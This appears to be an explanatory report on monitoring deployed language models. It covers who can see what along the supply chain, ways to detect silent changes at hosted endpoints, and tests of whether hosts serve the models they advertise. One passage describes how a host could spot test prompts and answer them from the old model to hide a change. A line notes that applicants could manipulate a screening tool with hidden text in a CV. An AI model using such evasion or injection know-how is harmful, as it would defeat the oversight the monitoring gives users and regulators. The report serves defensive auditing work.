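# Sharing the validation and monitoring of deployed AI models among providers, deployers, users, auditors and regulators

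## What is monitored after deployment, and who can see what

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves once people use it for real work. Developers test their models before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, and a model may behave differently once a business connects it to other software, gives it company documents and acts on the results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" to cover any measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation.

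Much of the difficulty comes from the number of organisations involved. A business that uses a large language model usually pays another company to run it, and that company can change what it serves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that the company may compress the model to save money, retrain it, or watermark its outputs, possibly without telling customers.

### One hiring tool and the companies behind it

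Suppose an employer scores job applications with a screening tool built by a software firm. The firm wrote instructions for comparing a CV with a job description, and it sends them with each CV to a general-purpose language model. A third company developed that model, and a fourth runs it on its own machines and charges for access.

The company that developed the model is the model provider, and the one that runs it is the host. The software firm is the system provider because it sells the finished product. The employer is the deployer, the recruiter who reads the scores is the end user, and the applicant is the affected person. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer".) Auditors and regulators examine this chain from outside. An endpoint is the address at which a host serves a particular model.

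One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider of ChatGPT, while Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), the software firm could also rent servers and host the model itself.

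Stein and colleagues group the information needed for monitoring by who holds it. Hosts usually know how much customers use a model and in which sectors, application developers know what people use it for, and evidence of harm is mostly found among the people affected. The table applies this division to the hiring tool, though contracts and laws can change individual entries.

| Party | Weights | Configuration | Logs | Real outcomes | Complaints |
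|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | The model as released, not the host's settings | Only if the host shares them | No | From hosts and direct customers |
| Host | Yes, the running copy | Serving software, chips, numerical precision | Requests and replies, if it keeps them | No | From the software firm |
| System provider (software firm) | Only if the weights are public | The tool's instructions and scoring rules | The tool's own records | What employers pass on | From employers |
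| Deployer (employer) | No | Job criteria and cut-off score | Scores and hiring decisions | How the people it hired turned out | From applicants and recruiters |
| End user (recruiter) | No | No | Scores on the screen | A few hires | What applicants mention |
| Affected person (applicant) | No | No | No | Their own result | Their own |
| Auditor | If a party grants access | If a party grants access | If a party grants access | If a party grants access | If a party grants access |
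| Regulator | If the law allows it | What the law lets it demand | What the law lets it demand | Reports it receives | Those that reach it |

No row in the table is complete. Suppose the tool starts giving lower scores to applicants with a gap in their employment. The employer might notice that its shortlists look different if it keeps count of who is on them, but it could not tell whether the host had compressed the model, the model provider had issued a new version or the software firm had reworded its instructions. The host would know if it had compressed the model, but would never hear about the shortlists. Stein and Dunlop (2024) conclude in *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that even "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information".

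The entries for logs depend on the hosting service's terms and settings. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models on a service called Amazon Bedrock. On AWS's *data protection* page for Bedrock, Amazon states that model providers cannot access the service's logs or customers' prompts and completions. But AWS's *data retention* page describes a setting under which Amazon may keep this material and share it with the model provider, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models. Under another setting, Amazon stores no record. In the hiring example, the software firm holds the account, so the employer may not know which setting applies to its applicants' CVs.

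No contract can supply all the data for the outcomes column. An employer that uses a screening tool learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, and most of the tool's decisions are rejections.

### Three questions a check can answer

A customer might first want to know whether the model has changed. To find out, they need black-box access (the ability to send inputs and read outputs) and a record of the endpoint's earlier behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count any systematic shift in the outputs as a change. Retraining, a new hidden instruction or different chips can each cause such a shift, and their method does not try to distinguish these causes.

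Checking whether an endpoint serves the model its host advertises requires a reference copy, meaning a copy of the model known to be authentic. An earlier record from the same endpoint does not help. Gao and colleagues could test hosts of Meta's Llama models because Meta had published the weights. If a provider keeps its weights private, outsiders have no reference copy, and the nearest substitute is the provider's own endpoint, which they also have to take on trust.

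The employer cares most about a third question, whether the tool is good enough for this use. To answer it, someone has to collect labelled cases, which are inputs for which a trusted person has recorded the right answer. These cases should come from the employer's own vacancies. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for tailoring assessments of real-world effects to the application in this way.

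An employer that can answer one of these questions still knows little about the other two. If a host compressed the model before its first customer arrived and has not altered it since, tests for change will find nothing, even though the host is not serving the original model. If a model provider openly releases a new version, the model has changed but still matches its label, and it may suit the job better or worse than before. An authentic model that has not changed in a year can still score applicants lower because of their names, a risk that Stein and Dunlop raise about recruiters who screen CVs with GPT-4.

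The software firm can send test prompts straight to the endpoint, but the employer usually sees only the tool, so it cannot tell whether a shift in the tool's scores comes from a change in the model or in the software around it.

### Why the same request gets different answers

All of these checks are harder because a model may give different replies to the same input. If the employer submits the same CV each Monday, the scores may differ even when nothing has changed.

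A language model works in tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token has a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at 0.5 and 0.453 at 2. The formula divides by $T$, so it can't be used at $T=0$, and software that offers a temperature of zero usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

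Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical replies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A host processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that endpoints give inconsistent replies mainly because batch size varies with server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The effect is usually too small to matter. But if the screening model rates "7" and "8" as almost equally likely scores for a CV, a tiny difference can decide which one it gives, and any explanation it then writes will follow from that score.

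Besides batching, Chauvin and colleagues cite another cause, that successive requests may go to different chips. Hosts also save time by reusing stored calculations when a new request begins with text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this reuse by sending every request alone, so that batches cannot vary. It also cites an earlier finding that benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software differed. A shift of that size would matter to an employer, even though the model had not changed.

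Some endpoints return log probabilities along with text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, so 0.637 becomes about −0.45 and 0.019 becomes about −3.96. Log probabilities can reveal a small shift that doesn't change which token is chosen. Chauvin and colleagues define them at temperature 1, before a token is drawn, which excludes the deliberate randomness of sampling. Some randomness remains, because the log probabilities fluctuated around an average when the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 hosts, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities.

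### Telling a change from noise

Because individual replies vary, a checker has to collect many and use a hypothesis test to determine whether two batches differ by more than the usual variation. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the endpoint has not changed, and measures how far the data depart from it.

Suppose the software firm sends the same prompt three times in March and three times in April, and records the log probability of one token each time. The readings are −0.41, −0.42 and −0.43 in March, and −0.46, −0.47 and −0.49 in April. If nothing has changed, the month attached to each reading is arbitrary, and the firm can compare the real split with all 20 ways of assigning three readings to each month. Only 2 of the 20 put the monthly averages as far apart as they are in the real data. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis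 and the test's other assumptions hold, which here is 2/20, or 0.10.

Testers usually report a difference when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the firm would not report a change here, even though every April reading is below every March reading. If there were four readings a month, separated just as cleanly, 2 of 70 groupings would match the real gap. The p-value would drop to about 0.03, and the firm would report a change. Chauvin and colleagues use this regrouping method, called a permutation test, on larger samples.

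A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed (a Type I error) or miss a real change (a Type II error). The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, a firm that tests an unchanged endpoint every hour should expect slightly more than one false alarm a day, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold or a rule for confirming alarms. A stricter threshold lowers the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change, unless the firm collects more data. MathWorks, which makes statistical software, notes that missed changes often come from small samples.

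People often misread p-values. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations, several of which apply directly to monitoring. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the model is unchanged. A large p-value does not show that the model stayed the same, since there may be too little data to detect a change. A very small one does not show that a change matters, because with enough data a test will detect trivial differences. A firm could have strong evidence that its endpoint had changed and still not know whether the tool now treats applicants worse.

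### What NIST's workshops recorded

Rao and colleagues conducted the fullest survey of the practical problems. They drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal staff, one for invited outside experts, and the largest for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They report over 250 attendees in total, although their figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They expanded the literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

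The result was six categories of monitoring. Applied to the hiring tool, they come out roughly like this:

- Functionality: does the tool still score CVs as intended?
- Operational: do the host's service and the software firm's servers stay up and respond consistently?
- Human factors: do recruiters understand the scores, and are the outputs of high quality?
- Security: can an applicant manipulate the score, for instance with hidden text in a CV?
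- Compliance: does the tool meet employment law and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what happens to the people in a labour market where many employers use such tools?

The three questions above fall mostly under functionality, where Rao and colleagues found that practitioners worried more about how to measure than about what to measure. One obstacle is a shortage of reliable correct answers to measure against, because these often arrive late, cost too much or never come. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

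Missing information comes up throughout. Participants complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and one said "we just don't have visibility" into what outside suppliers' applications will do with an organisation's data. Rao and colleagues also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to which a developer learns how customers use its model only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and reports it to the developer. This evidence supports the table but is not quite independent of it, because the literature search started from five papers, two of them by Stein and co-authors.

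The report's section "Responsibility – Who Monitors?" consists of questions. Participants asked who should monitor, who is responsible for resolving incidents, and who can act on what monitoring finds. One asked how monitoring could become "a more collaborative practice, rather than a closed technical process". Others pointed out that third-party evaluations are often one-off events and asked how to build something that lasts. Rao and colleagues describe their main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views, and they do not settle who should do the monitoring. Several later proposals try to answer that question.

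Another participant asked how to reduce the burden on end users of verifying that a model behaves as expected. NIST's *New Report* announcement of 9 March 2026 highlights this question and only a few others. Rao and colleagues list the roles at the largest workshop as hosts and compute providers, deployers, evaluators and academics. They do not list recruiters or job applicants, who see the least of the system.

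## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

### Running the same benchmark again

The obvious way to find out whether an endpoint has changed is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, on two dates and compare the scores. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with ChatGPT in 2023. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which recommends that deployers manage model updates like other software updates, says this drop came "without any version change". Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were explicitly different. If so, the study measured the difference between two releases of GPT-4 and isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a model without changing its name. A score like this can also fall for trivial reasons, since good code won't run as delivered if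 the model starts putting a sentence of explanation above it.

Customers can partly control such changes by choosing which model name they request. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, contrasts the alias "gpt-4o", which may move to a newer version whenever the provider updates it, with the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which should stay the same. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on an alias, the tool's scores can shift even though the firm hasn't changed its own code.

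A hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same name, for which the provider offered no dated version. One component of the measured bias had halved while a related component had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the shift. The model also reasoned before answering more often, in 59% of the June runs and in all of the later runs under the setting that came closest to restoring the earlier behavior.

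Repeating a benchmark often enough to catch such changes gets expensive. In 2025 Jacob Phillips set up DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, which is why it ended after 40 days, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A company could afford that for five models, but monitoring 189 endpoints at the same rate would cost about $69,000 a year.

Small benchmarks cost less to run but are noisy. The company MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that, with so few tasks, the daily pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). A fault that lowered the pass rate by five points for three days would probably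 go unnoticed.

### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues' method, published in December 2025, uses a one-letter prompt instead of a benchmark. The tester sends "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Hosts that support this return between 5 and 20 candidates. The tester collects $N$ replies this way, then another $N$ later.

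The candidates are not always the same, because a token that ranks twentieth in one reply may rank twenty-first in the next and drop off the list. The tester fills each gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the missing token cannot have scored higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones, and then to take the mean distance between the two sets of averages:

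$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in either batch, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the earlier and later batches. Suppose three tokens average −0.42, −1.90 and −3.10 in March, and −0.47, −1.80 and −3.25 in April. The distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so $S$ is 0.10. The formula uses absolute values so that increases for some tokens don't cancel out decreases for others.

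To decide whether 0.10 is more than noise, the tester applies the permutation test described earlier, regrouping all $2N$ replies at random many times and recalculating $S$ each time.

Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights, which slightly shifts its output even for a meaningless prompt. The single letter "x" can therefore reveal a change meant to affect, say, how the model answers medical questions. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest improved detection by only about 1%.

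### Testing the method on known changes

Testers rarely know when a model behind a commercial endpoint has really changed, so it is hard to measure how many changes a detection method misses. Chauvin and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, TinyChange, by making 58 altered copies of each of five models with public weights, for a total of 290 variants. They trained some copies further on 1 to 512 conversations. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. The original models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

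The researchers compared every variant with its original 1,000 times, using ten replies per prompt from each model, and also compared each original with itself. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the log probability requests with ordinary user conversations. They also tested the same variants with two other methods, 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known benchmark, and model equality testing, which compares samples of text.

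The main measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a comparison involving a changed model than to one involving an unchanged model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detects | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
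| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | About 1/1,000, possibly less | $0.14 |

The algebra questions were nearly as accurate overall as log probability tracking, and the two intervals overlap. The larger differences are in cost and sensitivity to small changes. With ordinary retraining, log probability tracking could detect the effect of a single training step. All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a cheaper kind of training that adjusts a model through a small set of added numbers. In one test model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step. The commercial models that most businesses use are also much larger than any of the five in the benchmark.

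The yearly costs assume that the tester sends each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, which were $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The letter "x" takes up 1.4 tokens on average, because some models add an extra token to it, and the reply is one token. A year has 8,760 hours, so the cost in dollars is:

$$8{,}760\times\frac{1.4\times 3+1\times 12}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.14$$

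That pays for one reading an hour, but a single reading can't be tested on its own. Ten new readings every hour would cost about $1.42 a year.

### Watching 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on 189 commercial endpoints run by ten hosts, sending "x" every hour over more than four months in 2025. They monitored each endpoint for about 12 weeks on average.

A study of this size needs a very strict alarm. If the researchers had tested every endpoint hourly at the usual threshold of 0.05, and nothing had changed anywhere, they should still have expected

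$$189\times 24\times 0.05\approx 227$$

false alarms a day. Over the whole study there would have been nearly 19,000. To get down to one false alarm a month across all the endpoints, the threshold would have to be about 0.000007. A permutation test with ten readings on each side cannot produce a p-value that low, because there are only 184,756 ways to divide 20 readings into two tens, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011.

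The field study used a different rule. Each hour, the researchers calculated $S$ between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevents an endpoint that always fluctuates from raising constant alarms. The first is strict, because an average gap of 1.0 between log probabilities means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The field study would therefore have missed many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. It also reacted slowly, because the newer window takes a full day to fill with readings made after a change.

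Even under this rule, there were 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They occurred on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten hosts. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, as they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. One of these endpoints was for a dated GPT-4o version that the researchers tracked from June to December.

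Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served only closed models, which fits the published counts, they changed about 0.3 times a year on average and the rest about 1.1 times. Public weights show exactly what the developer released, but a host can still alter its own copy or the software around it.

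Nobody outside the hosts knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues had written to some hosts in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the later cases, at the host Chutes, looked harmless. The tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had altered how the software splits text into tokens.

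Statisticians have better tools for repeated testing than a hand-picked threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a choice of when to raise an alarm, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test at the 0.05 level, repeated after every observation without correction for the repetition, raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. The paper studied pipelines in which one model grades another's answers, not endpoints, but the statistical difficulty is the same.

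The remedy in *Who Drifted* uses e-values, which behave much like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the endpoint has changed. If it has not changed, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. A tester can therefore check the e-value after every reading, raise the alarm if it reaches 20, and keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at or below 5%. In the same experiments, the e-value method detected a subtle real change that an older method, which also controlled false alarms, missed.

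### When the endpoint returns only text

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each reply. It depends on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more possible first tokens are tied or almost tied.

Suppose tokens A and B have the same raw score, no other token is likely to be chosen, and a small change in the model raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few replies would be enough. But if A's score had already been much higher than B's, the endpoint would return A every time at this low temperature, both before and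 after the change.

The paper derives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. With only two tokens in contention, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens, $T$ is the temperature and $\delta$ measures how strongly the change in the weights moves the gap between the two raw scores. Lowering $T$ shrinks the denominator. If the tokens are tied, $p$ stays at one half and the ratio grows without limit. If one is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$ and the ratio falls to zero.

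For example, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the fraction from 25 to 100 when there is a tie, but reduces it from about 0.0045 to less than a millionth when there is a lead of 1 in raw score. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition. It holds for almost any direction in which the weights might move, so the tester does not need to know what kind of change to expect.

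Exact ties are common, although in theory they should almost never happen because raw scores can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small variations between identical requests, so B3IT uses the same randomness that interferes with other tests.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts, three times each, with the temperature at zero, and keeps any prompt that gets more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts will show both 75% of the time. The tester then picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record how often each answer appears. Every later check takes just three requests per input. If the model has changed, one answer will usually dominate.

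The experiments measured how much the frequencies of the answers changed between the first batch and the second, and averaged this over the inputs. The simplest rule would be to raise an alarm whenever an answer from the first batch is missing from the second. With five inputs that each have two equally likely answers, this rule would raise false alarms in most checks, because three requests to an unchanged model with such an input all get the same answer a quarter of the time.

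On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly B3IT checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. That is roughly 15 times as much as log probability tracking, because each check takes 15 requests instead of one. The next best text-only method reached an AUC of only 0.61 at the same budget, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 hosts. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models to reason first. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the result is little evidence about the most expensive models. In the conference abstract, Chauvin and colleagues say that border inputs are easy to find on "non-reasoning"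 endpoints. This restriction matters because many newer models reason before they answer. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning altogether, so the researchers could not observe their first token.

The actual monitoring was smaller in scale. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Checking an endpoint hourly would have cost $0.52 a year at these endpoints' average prices. One of the eight changes has a documented explanation. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. It had announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

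### Fingerprints and public trackers

Testers using B3IT must find border inputs separately for each endpoint, and may need new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes sending the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. Its system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests and keeps the first token of each reply. It converts each token into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and these points together form the endpoint's fingerprint.

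The system compares two fingerprints by taking twice the average distance between points from different fingerprints and subtracting the average distance within each one. The result, called the energy distance, is zero in theory only if the two distributions match. The system sums this distance over all the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. Every few hours, it takes a new fingerprint, compares it with the first, and accumulates the evidence using e-values. When the evidence passes a set limit, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

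Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. They replaced one model with another, upgraded the version, switched the serving software, compressed the weights and altered the temperature. The system raised no false alarms and detected every change at the next fingerprint, except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints. These results are encouraging, but they come from short trials of a few large, deliberate changes and include no TinyChange score for comparison with the other methods. The system is also more expensive to run. Even if each of the 800 requests in a fingerprint cost no more than sending "x", a fingerprint every four hours would cost about $28 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

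An employer or a small software firm does not need to run any of this itself if somebody publishes the results. Leshin and colleagues publish theirs on a website called Stability Arena, which lists the changes at each endpoint and compares hosts that offer the same model. In November 2025 they tracked Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model, at several hosts. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, but at another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint counted as a change. An endpoint like that may be switching constantly between different machines or settings, which would leave no stable earlier state to compare it with.

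In December 2025 the system reported a change at the host Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such cases are valuable because hosts rarely confirm changes. Chauvin's team is still monitoring endpoints, and a website with live results is in progress, according to *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

Public trackers cover only the endpoints their operators choose. A business with its own customized model or a private contract with a host would still have to run the tests itself.

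### How a change can escape detection

Hosts can make all of these tests harder, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through the gateway OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly to OpenAI. With 16 output tokens, a year of hourly log probability tracking would cost about $1.70 instead of $0.14. That is still cheap, but the method cannot be used at all if a host stops returning log probabilities.

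Hosts have a legitimate reason to withhold log probabilities, since researchers have used them to recover technical details of private models, including the size of their internal layers. Chauvin asks hosts to provide them mainly for models with public weights and for less advanced models, where theft is not a concern.

A host could also recognize the tests, since few real customers send the letter "x" every hour. A host that wanted to conceal a change could then answer those requests from the old model or from stored results. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt a host's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but only if somebody is looking for the inconsistencies. A software firm could make its tests harder to spot by varying the prompts and sending them among its normal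 requests. Border inputs help a little because they differ from one endpoint to the next.

Other changes go undetected even though nobody is hiding them. A test that checks only the first token will miss a setting that shortens later parts of the reply. A fault that affects only a fraction of requests is also hard to detect. At their peak, the infrastructure bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to one Claude model. If a fault of that size changed the log probabilities in the affected replies, the average across all replies would shift by only 16% as much as the average for the affected ones, which might be too little to trigger a strict alarm.

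An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. Parasail's new hardware and Together AI's new model both counted as changes, and only the hosts' own statements distinguished them. Finding the cause can be slow even with full access to the system. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the source of one 2026 fault in Claude Code.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change has made anyone worse off. To find out, the firm behind the hiring tool would have to rerun it on CVs that experienced recruiters had already assessed, and see whether the scores had become less accurate or less fair. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method as a cheap test that runs all the time and prompts a more thorough one when it detects a change. At the average rate of detected changes in their field study, the firm would have to repeat its full assessment about once a year for each endpoint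 it uses.

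## Checking that a host serves the model it advertises

### Why a host might serve something else

Running a large model is expensive, and many ways of making it cheaper also change its answers. For example, a host can quantize the weights, storing each one with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed copy fits on fewer chips. This often does little harm, but some compressed models perform much worse. In August 2025 Willison reproduced a chart of one open model's test scores at different hosts. The model scored 93.3% at six hosts and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which advertises highly compressed models that "retain original accuracy".

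A host could also charge for the advertised model while running a cheaper one, for some or all requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls replacing the model on only a fraction of requests "dilution". According to *API-TAIL* (2026), small fractions are the hardest to detect and the most economically relevant, because the host saves money while most replies still come from the advertised model.

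Other discrepancies are mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, writes in its post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Hosts also choose default instructions, length limits and serving software, usually without documenting them. Of the nine hosts that Gao and colleagues examined in 2024, only two disclosed a practice that would alter a model's outputs. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new request is similar to an old one.

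### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues detect such differences with a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, collects several replies from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. In their main experiments, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. The tester collected an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 each from the endpoint and the reference copy.

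Looking for identical replies would not work, since a model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice. The test instead compares replies position by position. Its string kernel, a measure of similarity between two texts, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then combines three averages of this count. If $P$ is the reference copy's distribution of replies and $Q$ the endpoint's,

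$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 11. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the endpoint served the reference model, the three averages would be equal apart from sampling noise, and the MMD would be close to zero. The tester can get a p-value with the permutation test described earlier, or by drawing many pairs of batches from the reference copy to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

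The kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position. So two models that used each token equally often at each position would have an MMD of zero, even if they combined the tokens differently. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that could detect any difference need far more replies.

The formula also shows why dilution is hard to detect. If a host sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to another model, the MMD is only $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if the host replaced the model completely. For example, if the host diverts one request in ten, the MMD is a hundredth of its value under complete replacement.

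In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but this matters little because hosts commonly use 16 bits and few customers would object. Commercial endpoints pose a more serious problem because they often return text without token boundaries, so the tester has to compare characters. When comparing characters for Llama-3.1 8B, the test always detected one kind of 4-bit compression, but it detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms. It detected replacement with GPT-4o mini every time and replacement with the larger Llama-3.1 70B in 75% of cases.

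In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 real endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At the most expensive endpoint, an audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the set of prompts.

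These results don't show that 11 endpoints were running cheaper models. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference copy's, and a lower temperature could cause that even with the original weights. But the differences were not trivial, since Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A pass is also weak evidence that a host serves the model it advertises. Together AI had disclosed quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. This would be expected if the compression was mild, because the test can hardly detect mild compression. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication. The size of a deviation is only a rough guide to its effect on quality. On a set of programming tasks, it accounted for about 39% of the variation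 in accuracy gaps between endpoints.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

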